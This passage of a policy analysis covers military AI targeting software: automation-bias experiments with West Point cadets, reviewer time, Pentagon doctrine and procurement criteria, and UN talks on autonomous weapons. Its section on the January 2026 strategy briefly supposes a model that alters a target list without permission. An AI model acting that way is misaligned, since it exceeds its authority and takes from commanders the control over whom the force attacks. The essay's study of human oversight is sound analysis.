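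Limiting what people may override resolves part of the conflict. Suppose the software's 80 errors are 50 civilian buildings that it classed as military and 30 military buildings that it classed as civilian. The analysts rightly take 20 of the 50 off the target list but wrongly add 40 other civilian buildings, bringing the total to 100 errors. If they could only remove targets, the total would fall to 60, fewer than the software makes alone. In practice they would also remove some genuine military buildings, and soldiers under fire might die as a result. But people who can only remove targets cannot put a civilian building on the list, and they can still answer for every attack that goes ahead. On Kahn and colleagues' account of the *Vincennes*, such a rule would have protected the airliner.

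No adjustment of this kind completely removes the disagreement. If a fully automatic defence stops nine missiles out of ten, and one that waits for an officer's approval stops five, requiring approval means that more of the people it defends will die. Most people would presumably give up individual approval there, especially since the targets are missiles. They might still insist on it for an attack on a person, where waiting a few minutes usually does less harm and a mistake is irreversible.

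### The West Point experiment

There is little evidence on how often soldiers catch a machine's errors. Kahn and colleagues provide what they call the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 of the 529 cadets they had invited at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university, drawn from a 2022 survey of the public in nine countries.

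The participants had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings, wing tips and tail whether it belonged to their own side or to the enemy. They did five practice rounds, then ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of ten or seven seconds. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The advice, which was right or wrong at random, came from either an AI program or a human analyst. The survey described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

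The main comparison covers the easier rounds with advice from AI, in which participants could see enough to work out the right answer themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch to the AI's right answer | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated probability of following wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

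The last row is higher because it counts only trials in which the AI was wrong. It also adjusts for age, sex, knowledge of AI, attitudes to it and practice scores. On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did, and the difference is too large to be due to chance. Adjusting for practice scores matters because people who can barely do a task have good reason to take advice. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got only 52%, about what guessing would achieve.

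Kahn and colleagues also conclude that both groups were far more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. That finding looks weaker. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 trials with advice. The comparison covers 516, so it seems to include trials in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. About half the advice was right, so 229 rejections would mean that cadets refused nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. It is more likely that many of them kept a correct first answer that matched the advice. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

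The researchers are also cautious about the main result. Cadets are not experienced officers, and the study cannot prove that military training caused the difference. The three-year gap between the surveys is another weakness, because the public had much more contact with AI by 2025, although the researchers argue that the aircraft task did not depend on it. They measured only one form of automation bias, acting on wrong advice. The other form, failing to act because the machine raised no alarm, matters more for Minab, where some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated records. The cadets also had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, whereas an analyst who opens a target nomination usually sees the software's answer first.

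Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, but whether the adviser was a person or a program made little difference. Deferring more to a tested adviser is sensible if the description is true. But an inflated test result could both get a poor system into service and persuade its users to stop checking it.

Other research suggests that automation bias depends on people's experience with AI and on how consistent the machine's accuracy is. In their full public survey of 9,000 adults, published in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much, and those with more knowledge used it better. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people accept more of a machine's errors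 when its accuracy is constant than when it varies.

Better software can make reviewers less alert, which can cancel much of its benefit. Suppose a program makes 50 errors in 1,000 nominations and alert reviewers catch 80% of them, so 10 get through. Engineers then cut the errors to 10. The reviewers now see 99 good nominations for every bad one, check less carefully and catch only 20% of the errors, so eight get through. The 80% and 20% figures are invented, but a buyer who tests only the software could not detect a drop of any size in the reviewers' catch rate.

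### How much time a review takes

A requirement for human review means little unless it states how good the review must be. If 50 of 1,000 nominated targets are wrong, reviewers who catch 80% of the errors let 10 through, while reviewers who catch 20% let 40 through. The share of wrong targets on the list falls from 5% to about 1% in the first case but only to about 4% in the second, even though a person reviews every target in both.

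Twenty reviewers working eight hours without a break have 9.6 minutes for each of the 1,000 nominations. If two people must agree on each one, they have less than five minutes. At 1,000 nominations an hour, the public goal for Maven, the same twenty people would have 72 seconds for each nomination. One officer said reviews for Israel's Lavender took 20 seconds, although Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong.

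Ten minutes may be enough to review a missile launcher in an empty field, but a building in a town takes longer because the reviewer has to find recent pictures, work out who uses the place and ask about anything odd. If each review takes half an hour, 1,000 nominations require 500 hours of work, or 63 reviewers on eight-hour shifts. A headquarters with only twenty reviewers must nominate fewer targets or accept worse reviews. Wood and Rebera suggest treating judgement as a finite resource. A commander could plan for it in the same way as for fuel or munitions, giving more reviewer time to the building than to the launcher.

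Time doesn't help a reviewer who has nothing to check the nomination against. An analyst who looked only at the database entry for the school in Minab would have found a military building, however long they looked. The analyst needed to compare the entry with a source independent of that record, such as a recent satellite picture. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best protection against automation bias is a design that makes users engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Some simplistic or demanding explanations from the software lead people to trust it when they shouldn't. A headquarters could have reviewers record their own view of a site before they see the software's label, as the cadets did with the aircraft.

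Reviewers also need training in what the software does not do. Some staff using Maven before Minab reportedly misunderstood this. Directive 3000.09 requires training in the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of a weapon's autonomy, and a ministry could require the same for decision-support systems.

Finally, reviewers need the authority to refuse. If an analyst marks a record as doubtful and a commander approves the strike for the sake of speed, as CNN's sources said happened with some Iranian targets, the analyst has caught the error but not prevented it. A rule could hold a doubtful nomination until someone resolves the doubt, and require a commander who overrides the hold to sign and give a reason. That would serve both purposes of human judgement, because an analyst's warning could stop a strike, and a commander who overrode the warning would be accountable if it was right.

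Reviewers who wrongly reject 10% of the 950 correct nominations exclude 95 genuine targets, and a commander losing troops to those targets will press them to approve more. A ministry therefore has to measure both wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections, in exercises and in service. The Pentagon may not be equipped to do this. Three of the ten AI project officials who answered a US Government Accountability Office survey did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

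### Doctrine, legislation and the understanding with China

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on joint targeting, the official procedures the US armed forces use to decide what to attack. The Pentagon has not released the document, but Bloomberg reviewed it, and The Straits Times published Bloomberg's account as *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

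When people monitor attacks instead of initiating them, attacks they have no time to review go ahead rather than wait. Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, but reviewers have time for only 300 and catch 80% of the errors among those. If every attack needs approval, the other 700 nominations wait, and about three wrong ones are approved. If attacks go ahead unless a monitor objects, the 700 also go ahead unreviewed, adding about 35 errors for a total of about 38.

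The doctrine prepares for a time when commanders may decide less, but it does not order this change now. Its appendix on the history of automation in targeting states that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking or proactive communications", and the doctrine elsewhere warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. Commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area, and for compliance with the law of armed conflict. The doctrine also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions that involve AI but, according to Bloomberg, does not supply any.

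In June the Pentagon announced new AI tools that would scan intelligence continuously and offer commanders options. It said the tools would not select or strike targets autonomously. Some targeting specialists told Bloomberg that more automation could improve human review, for example by comparing target records with public sites such as Google Maps and passing any anomaly to a person.

The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to put more of the requirement into law. Its draft of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2027, finished on 10 June, keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft also requires human operators to be able to supervise a system, intervene, end its operation and take manual control. They must receive adequate monitoring data, and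 the system must record the data and logic behind its selection of targets. The draft would also write the directive's review process into law, create a register of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The records could matter most for decision-support systems. If the law had covered such software, they might have shown after Minab how Maven ranked the school and who saw which warning. The draft seems to cover it in at least one place, since NOTUS reports that it would forbid using AI to plan attacks without appropriate levels of human judgement, though it does not describe what that judgement would look like. The conditions in the published accounts concern what the machine must make possible, and none gives the reviewer a minimum time, a second source of evidence or the right to refuse.

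Republicans on the committee accepted the text, which largely follows a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI, so it is not an attempt to hold back the military's use of the technology. It would make the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds, responsible for much of the testing. In early October, The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* still treated the final act as undecided, including a related Senate plan for a command for robotic and autonomous systems.

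The most prominent promise of human involvement is also the least specific. On 20 November, after President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes two versions of the commitment: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

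The first version would cover each of the 13,000 targets that US forces struck in Iran. The second might require only a president's order to begin the war, after which software could choose every target. Even the first would leave open how much the person must know and how much time they must have. Sky News Arabia noted that Bessent did not mention a written agreement, a definition of a major operation or a means of verification. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that eight days after his interview, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

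## Legal and moral limits that good performance does not remove

Accurate software and careful reviewers can still produce a list of people whom a force has no right to attack. Many lawyers and campaigners therefore hold that some uses of AI stay unlawful or wrong however well the system works. In 2023, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, the General Assembly's disarmament committee heard that even if an algorithm could determine what is legal, it could "never determine what is ethical". People often defend this view with stories of machines that made mistakes, which only shows the need for better machines. The argument has to work for a machine that makes none:

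1. The law of armed conflict places its duties on people and states, and software cannot fulfil them in their place.
2. Some of these duties, above all proportionality, call for a judgement of value that no measurement can settle.
3. Some ways of choosing whom to attack or watch are objectionable in themselves, even if they pick out exactly the people they were designed to find.
4. Therefore a system can pass every test for a use, and the use can still be unlawful or wrong.

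Someone who thinks performance criteria are enough can reply that each of these worries would count as a performance failure if the specification were better. If a program marks the wrong sort of person, the buyer should specify the right sort and test for that.

### Duties and values

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty of 1977, addresses its main rules on precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". By itself, this wording rules out very little software. An officer who uses a rangefinder still has the duty to aim at a lawful target, and nobody objects to the rangefinder. The wording does more to restrict how people may use a program's output. A commander who approves a strike because a program has rated it lawful, and who knows nothing else about it, has not made the assessment that the treaty requires, even if the rating is right. A more accurate rating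 would not change this, but a program that set out the evidence would help.

Proportionality is harder to reduce to a specification. Software might predict that destroying a bridge will kill eight civilians and delay an enemy column by a day. Testers can compare such predictions with the results of earlier attacks. But two commanders can accept both figures, make no factual error, and still disagree about whether eight deaths are excessive for a day's delay.

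Engineers could train a model on commanders' past decisions and score it by how often it agrees with them. If those commanders accepted 15 civilian deaths for one junior fighter, the model would learn to recommend the same, and a high score would show only that it imitates them well. Some decisions are still clearly wrong. Killing 200 people to destroy one lorry is excessive on any reasonable view, and international tribunals have judged attackers by what a reasonably well-informed person in their position would have expected. Software that sends such extreme cases to a lawyer would be useful, and testers could check that it does so, but it would not decide closer cases.

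### People marked by a pattern of behaviour

A program might mark men for attack based on their patterns of behaviour, as Lavender reportedly did. US forces reportedly did something similar with older methods in "signature strikes", drone attacks in Pakistan and Yemen on men whose names they did not know but who behaved like militants. Suppose a new program is right about 99% of the men it marks.

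Whether an accurate program can lawfully be used to choose targets depends partly on what it is trained to predict. If its designers train it to predict who will take up arms within a month, it will correctly mark some men who have not yet done so. Under the Protocol, civilians lose their protection only for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities. A man who will join an armed group next month is still a civilian today, and a correct forecast does not make it lawful to kill him. Designers can address this problem by training the program to find people who are fighters now, but they have to take that specification from the law.

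If choosing targets by profile were wrong in itself, much of ordinary warfare would be wrong too. Soldiers have always attacked this way, since they identify enemies by their uniforms and artillery crews rarely know whom they are firing at. Some critics still think it degrading to kill a man because he fits a profile, even when the method finds only current fighters.

An important difference between a uniform and a pattern of phone calls is that the wearer knows the uniform makes him a target. A man marked for changing his phone and sleeping at his cousin's house doesn't know which habits count against him, so he can't explain or drop them. This objection matters little for the 99 fighters in every 100 marked men, who know that they are fighters. It is serious for the remaining man, who may die for ordinary conduct. Higher accuracy reduces the number of people in his position but gives those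 who remain no better chance to clear themselves. The reply from specification therefore answers most of the worry about behavioural targeting, but a smaller objection to secret criteria remains.

### Accurate surveillance at home

The usual criticism of mass screening is that false alarms far outnumber true detections. That criticism would not apply to a domestic system that combined phone locations, camera footage, purchases and messages and never made a mistake, but officials could still use the system to find out who attended a demonstration, who has seen a psychiatrist or who met a reporter.

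A surveillance system that identifies demonstrators does more harm as it becomes more accurate. If it could identify only 60% of them, the rest would remain anonymous. If people expect it to identify everyone, some may stay home, and a source may decide not to call a reporter, even if the system never misidentifies anyone. Anthropic tried to exclude its models from two uses, surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons. Surveillance is a much clearer example of a limit that does not depend on performance.

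A defender of performance criteria could count it as a failure whenever the system answers a query that no warrant covers. Testers might submit 1,000 queries, 100 of them without a warrant, and count how many of the 100 the system blocks. This would be a sensible test, but if a legislature abolished the warrant requirement, a system that answered all 1,000 queries would pass, and the people under surveillance would be worse off.

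Current law also does not always set limits where critics would. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it did not read the ruling as covering location data it bought from brokers. Showing that the data were accurate would do little to reassure people who object to this practice.

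Performance still matters to anyone who defends surveillance, because a system that finds no attackers provides no security to weigh against the lost privacy. Good results can show how much security a system provides, but not how much privacy a society should give up for it, so the reply from specification fails in this case.

### A lawful target whom a soldier might spare

George Orwell wrote that during the Spanish Civil War he once held his fire when an enemy soldier ran along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. The man was a lawful target because he had not surrendered and was not too badly wounded to fight. Attackers must spare anyone who has surrendered or is that badly wounded, so a program that marked such a person as a target would have made an error.

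Wood and Rebera count restraint, compassion and mercy among the virtues of a good soldier, and they doubt that software can exercise the judgement these require. But designers could program a weapon to hold fire on half-dressed men. It would do so every time, including when a frightened soldier would have fired, and the men would survive even if the weapon had exercised no judgement.

If a force had a fixed rule to spare half-dressed soldiers, an enemy who discovered it could send men forward half-dressed, and the force would soon drop the rule. Individual mercy is harder to exploit because the enemy can't predict it. Still, there appear to be no figures on how often soldiers spare lawful targets, and Orwell admitted that he was a poor shot and was thinking chiefly about getting back to his own trench. It would be rash to assume that automation removes a great deal of mercy from war.

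A more practical problem is that decision-support systems can leave out details that might prompt an officer to spare someone, even though the officer has the authority to do so. The officer who approves an attack may see a position on a map and the words "hostile, 96%". Orwell held back partly because the man was holding up his trousers as he ran, which such an entry would omit. A buyer can require the software to show recent pictures, and testers can check that it does. That would satisfy people who worry about lost information, but not those who think a person must always make the decision to kill.

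### Legal review under Article 36

States have a procedure for identifying unlawful weapons before anyone uses them. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United Kingdom and China are parties to the Protocol, while the United States and Israel are not. The United States still reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

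Reviewers usually start by checking whether a treaty bans the weapon outright. They then ask whether it would cause unnecessary suffering or is indiscriminate by nature, because nobody can aim it at a military objective or limit its effects. Error rates are important evidence on whether a weapon is indiscriminate, but a weapon with low error rates still fails the review if a treaty bans it. Passing the review does not make every attack with the weapon lawful, since the commander has to apply the law again to each target. Additional Protocol I doesn't require states to publish their reviews.

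Lawyers disagree about whether this duty covers software such as Maven or Lavender. On a narrow reading, a means of warfare is equipment that inflicts harm, and a method is a way of using that equipment. Target-ranking software would then fall outside the duty, because it gives information to a person, as a map or a radio does. If the duty covered every such aid, a ministry would also have to review its weather forecasts.

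Supporters of a broader reading point out that the treaty lists means and methods in addition to weapons, so it presumably covers more than munitions. Software that draws up the target list can have more effect on who dies than the choice of bomb does. A force that moves from 50 target nominations a day made by hand to 1,000 ranked by software has arguably adopted a new method.

The broader reading seems to suit the purpose of Article 36 better, and it need not cover the weather forecast. Reviewers could ask whether a program's output normally leads to an attack on a particular person or place. Target ranking would meet that test, but general translation would not. Some programs would be hard to classify, such as one that alerts analysts to lorries at a shed, and a state that is unsure can review them anyway.

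A review might not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab. International law doesn't prohibit software that lists buildings, so reviewers would probably have approved Maven with conditions. Those conditions would have helped only if one had concerned the age of the records. Because models are updated frequently, someone also has to decide when a retrained model has changed enough to need a new review.

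The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) accepts that decision-support software could help commanders protect civilians, for instance by showing where civilians are, and does not ask states to ban it. It recommends that the software support human judgement instead of replacing it. Users should know the software's limits and check its output against other sources, and forces should slow down when they would otherwise have too little time for the judgements the law requires.

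Checking and training are easy to defend on performance grounds, since they catch mistakes. Slowing down would be worthwhile even with perfect software, because a commander would still need time to decide whether the expected deaths were excessive. In the title it gave its president's 24 November speech to the UN Security Council, the ICRC (2026) opposes letting any "weapon, technology or method of war" put the fighting beyond human control, wording broad enough to include decision-support systems.

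### Two bans that the Red Cross proposes

The ICRC wants binding law on autonomous weapons. According to tv3.lt, a Lithuanian news site, the law would ban weapons that act unpredictably and weapons designed or used directly against people. Other autonomous weapons would face restrictions. Such proposals can be classified by whether their supporters would drop them if the technology became flawless.

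The ban on unpredictable weapons is based on how they perform. If nobody can foresee what a weapon will attack, a commander can't limit its effects. If engineers made the weapon predictable and proved it in proper tests, the ban and the reason for it would no longer apply.

The ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people would still apply to a machine that never mistook a civilian for a fighter. Its supporters think it is wrong to let a machine select a human being to kill, however well it performs in tests. The UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president jointly appealed for new rules in August, and The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes the warning that the world is "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line".

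Some people may nevertheless support this ban because of how machines perform. A person's legal status can change within a second when he raises his hands to surrender, and machines may be bad at detecting this. Anyone who supports the ban only for this reason should be ready to lift it once machines can detect such changes reliably.

Weapons that attack vehicles are a hard case for the moral objection. An autonomous weapon that destroys a tank also kills its crew, yet a ban on weapons aimed directly at people would not cover it. One answer is that the weapon selects the tank as a military object and nobody has reduced the crew to a profile, though this distinction might matter little to the crew. Another is that a tank is easier to recognise and cannot surrender as a person can, but that is again an argument about performance. The moral objection is probably better at explaining why many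 people want the ban than at explaining its exact limits.

A drone strike that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July shows how much both bans would leave to existing law. According to a *New York Times* investigation reported by Outlook India (2026), Russian operators directed the drone to the station, where its software apparently selected a specific target, believed to be propane tanks. The evidence came from Ukrainian officials, specialists and an examination of the wreckage, and Russia has not confirmed the account. If it is right, the drone may have behaved predictably and aimed at an object. The main legal question would then be whether the people who sent it could lawfully attack a petrol station at all, as it would be for a remotely piloted drone.

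### The vote in New York and the conference in Geneva

In October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which includes all member states, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. According to tv3.lt, the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the nine that abstained.

| Vote on autonomous weapons | For | Against | Abstained |
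|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| Full General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

Support rose by seven votes between the two committee votes, which are the fair comparison, and the request also became stronger. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), the 2025 text called for states to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The 2026 text calls for them to negotiate one. The full Assembly does not appear to have voted on the 2026 text by late November, and its resolutions would not bind states to a treaty in any case.

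A month later the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva for their five-yearly review conference. In a video message, Secretary-General António Guterres asked them for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on such rules. About 100 countries supported regulation, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it. The five states that lost the vote in New York could not block the resolution there, but in Geneva the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one country can stop a proposal (WAMC, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*,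 2026).

The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise that gives a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) says this could be a binding protocol. The Swiss chair expects the work to help determine which weapons states should ban and which they should only regulate, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots' as 128 States delay* (2026). The compromise goes further than the previous decade of talks, in which the parties never agreed to draft an instrument. But they have not committed to making the result binding, and any party can block it in 2028. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity.

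The United States had proposed a non-binding document within five years, while the ICRC and campaigners wanted the work finished in one. The two-year timetable is closer to the one-year deadline, but the legal form is still open, so the document could still be non-binding.

Britain accepted the compromise after arguing for years that existing law was enough. In a parliamentary answer reported in UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*, the defence minister Luke Pollard said that people must remain responsible and accountable for decisions on the use of force. He also spoke of "context-appropriate human involvement", which sets no more of a minimum than the American "appropriate levels of human judgment". Britain was not among the five states that voted against the October resolution.

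China's position is less clear. Its defence ministry said in March that weapons using AI must remain under human control, and China has supported negotiations under the convention, but it abstained in October. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told reporters that China deliberately keeps its position ambiguous.

None of this would do much about software for intelligence or target recommendation. The talks concern only autonomous weapons, which Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) distinguishes by their reliance on "sensor processing rather than human input". The ICRC notes that a system that uses AI only to analyse intelligence is not necessarily an autonomous weapon. The experts agreed on their own definition in September, but AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported at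 the time that it was not yet public.

The General Assembly has a separate process on military AI as a whole, which can cover decision-support systems. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records that the Assembly voted in December 2025, by 167 to 5, to hold informal exchanges in Geneva. These exchanges can't create obligations by themselves. The United States voted against the resolution after supporting the previous year's. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* quotes the US objection that the text "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" of further international work.

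On the same day, the Assembly demanded human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. The demand covers software that isn't itself a weapon and makes no exception for software that performs well. The vote was 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, and the United States, Britain, France and Russia voted against. The Assembly has made no comparable demand for conventional targeting. Even if the Geneva talks produced a binding treaty in 2028 with both of the ICRC's bans, an air force could still use software to rank people for attack based on their phone records, as long as an officer approved each name.

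## How governments have set purchasing criteria in practice

No treaty sets conditions for decision-support systems, so each defence ministry chooses its own criteria for buying them. The United States has published some of the most detailed criteria, and they changed considerably during 2026.

### American policy before 2025

In 2020 the Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles, under which its use of AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The last two resemble performance criteria. A reliable system must have explicit, well-defined uses, and testers must check its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service. A governable system must let people detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

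A 2021 memorandum added six tenets for applying the principles. One is to write responsible AI into a system's requirements, which specify what a supplier must build. The Department of Defense's 2022 implementation plan argued that responsible AI would speed up adoption by removing uncertainty and hesitancy. But the tenets were never binding. Alissa Czyz, who later directed a review of the subject for Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), told NPR that they were "a memo" and "not a department instruction".

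The tenets also gave purchasing officers little help in choosing between detectors. USNI News' *GAO Report on DoD Artificial Intelligence Guidance* (2023) reproduces the auditors' finding that the department had not issued department-wide guidance on buying AI and had no timeline for doing so. Some offices had written informal advice, for example on data rights.

The framework that accompanied President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024 banned some uses of AI. For uses it classed as high-impact, it required a risk assessment, realistic testing and continued monitoring. President Trump rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance in June 2026, when he signed NSPM-11.

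### The January 2026 strategy

A strategy memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026 makes each of two standards a "primary procurement criterion" (Department of War, 2026). The first is that the department can deploy a supplier's latest models within 30 days of their public release. The second is a set of benchmarks for "model objectivity", which the department's Chief Digital and AI Office had 90 days to establish. The memorandum also orders officials to add clauses allowing any lawful use to every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July.

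A "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly under the department's chief of research and engineering, may waive requirements that do not come from a statute. The memorandum orders officials to eliminate "blockers" in a list of areas that includes test and evaluation. It does not make clear whether testing is itself a blocker or is being held up by one. Either way, the board has wide powers, because many of the safeguards against a bad purchase are only department policy, including the ethical principles, the tenets and, on the face of it, Directive 3000.09's demand for human judgement. The board cannot waive the law of armed conflict or the operational testing that Congress requires for major weapons programmes. If the Senate's draft defence act passes, the board will also be unable to waive the directive's review process. It is unclear which requirements, if any, the board has waived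 so far.

Hegseth tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum does not define alignment, which in AI research usually means that a system pursues the goals its makers or users intend. A model that misreads an instruction while drafting a travel claim is imperfectly aligned, and so is a model that alters a target list without permission. Hegseth applies the same judgment to both. The strategy's seven flagship projects cover a similar range, from giving three million personnel access to commercial models to developing AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

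The department has serious reasons to hurry. Commercial models improve within months, while Hegseth complained in a January speech at SpaceX that the department's staffing and committee cycles take months or years. An old model can get people killed if it misses launchers that a newer one would have found. Soldiers also can't discover what a tool is good for until they have it, so the memorandum calls for field trials with feedback "within days not years". It also requires systems with replaceable components, which would let engineers remove a poor model as quickly as they install a good one. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use*, Japan's defence ministry concluded from the war in Iran that AI was speeding up American decisions and that Japanese forces must not fall behind. The ministry reached that conclusion in September.

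The department's internal measures may influence purchases as much as the two named criteria do. Under the memorandum, the department decides which systems to fund or retire mainly by how much people use them and how they affect the mission. Usage is easy to count but is weak evidence of quality. For example, Maven's rapid growth in users doesn't show how many of its target nominations were right. Officials could define mission effect to include attacks on the wrong targets, but the public text doesn't define it and mentions civilians only as employees of the department.

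### The 30-day criterion

The 30-day criterion measures how quickly a new model can reach the forces, which is only loosely related to how capable the model is. Suppose supplier A's new model misjudges 8% of buildings and is running on classified networks ten days after its release. Supplier B's model misjudges 4%, but B needs 45 days for security work. Only A meets the criterion. An official could still choose B, since a primary criterion need not be the only one. But B's lower error rate would count under the other primary criterion only if the objectivity benchmarks measure accuracy.

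A release date is some evidence of capability, because suppliers rarely launch a flagship model that is worse than their last one. Still, a newer model isn't better at everything, as the test of invented software packages showed. A specialised launcher detector may never be released publicly, and a supplier may also withhold its strongest model. The criterion makes most sense for general-purpose language models, which the memorandum seems to be written for.

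Thirty days is also a short time to test a general model, which could need 150,000 trials to cover just 50 tasks. Software can score many of these trials. But if specialists had to judge every answer, at five minutes each, the work would take 12,500 hours, enough to occupy about 52 people for eight hours a day over the full 30 days. Trials with analysts would add to that time.

Testers could learn a lot in 30 days if they had their tasks, labelled data and evaluation harness ready on the day of a model's release. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* reports on a review of weapons testing in general, in which auditors studied companies that bring complex products to market quickly. These companies involve testers early and test repeatedly during development. The Defense Department's policies for software and urgent purchases partly reflected these practices, but its policies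 for the programmes that account for most of its weapons spending largely did not.

Whether to test before deploying depends on how likely a new model is to have a serious flaw, and on how soon somebody would notice it. Suppose the model in service gets 5% of nominations wrong. Its replacement gets 4% wrong if it is sound but 20% if it has a hidden flaw, and it will be in use for 180 days before the next one arrives. The force can deploy it at once, or keep the old model while testers spend 60 days looking for the flaw. If the tests always find a flaw, the average error rates over the 180 days are:

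| Chance of a hidden flaw | Deploy at once, nobody notices a flaw | Deploy at once, staff go back to the old model after 20 days if there is a flaw | Test for 60 days first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.2% | 4.0% | 4.3% |
| 10% | 5.6% | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| 25% | 8.0% | 4.7% | 4.5% |

If nobody would notice a flaw in service, testing a model first gives fewer errors than deploying it at once when the chance of a flaw exceeds about 2%. That threshold rises to about 17% if staff monitor the model closely and withdraw a flawed one within 20 days. So whether Hegseth is right about speed could depend on how well a force monitors its software.

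An average also hides the bad case. At 1,000 nominations a day, a flawed model would produce 4,000 wrong ones in the 20 days before staff withdrew it, compared with 1,000 from the old model over the same period. Such errors are more serious in targeting than in summarizing, because a headquarters can correct a poor summary but can't undo an attack on the wrong building.

The memorandum allows a sensible compromise but doesn't require it. It calls for arrangements that enable deployment within 30 days, but does not say that every use must begin by then. Officials could let staff draft briefings with a new model from the thirtieth day and keep the old model for target nominations until testers had finished.

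### The objectivity criterion

The memorandum rules out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with their ability to give "objectively truthful" answers. The concern has some basis. A July 2025 executive order, which told federal agencies to buy truthful, ideologically neutral language models, cited a model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures in images. A supplier's training could also distort a model's answers about a current adversary, and an intelligence officer might not notice.

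For plain questions of fact, requiring objectivity adds little to requiring accuracy. If a model gives the wrong name for an enemy division's commander, the answer is wrong whether the cause is ideology or a bad source. Enemy intent is a harder case. Suppose a neighbouring country has moved a tank brigade to the border, and a general asks whether it will attack within three days. The neighbour's leaders may not have decided yet, in which case there is no settled intention to report. The model can only give a probability, such as 30%.

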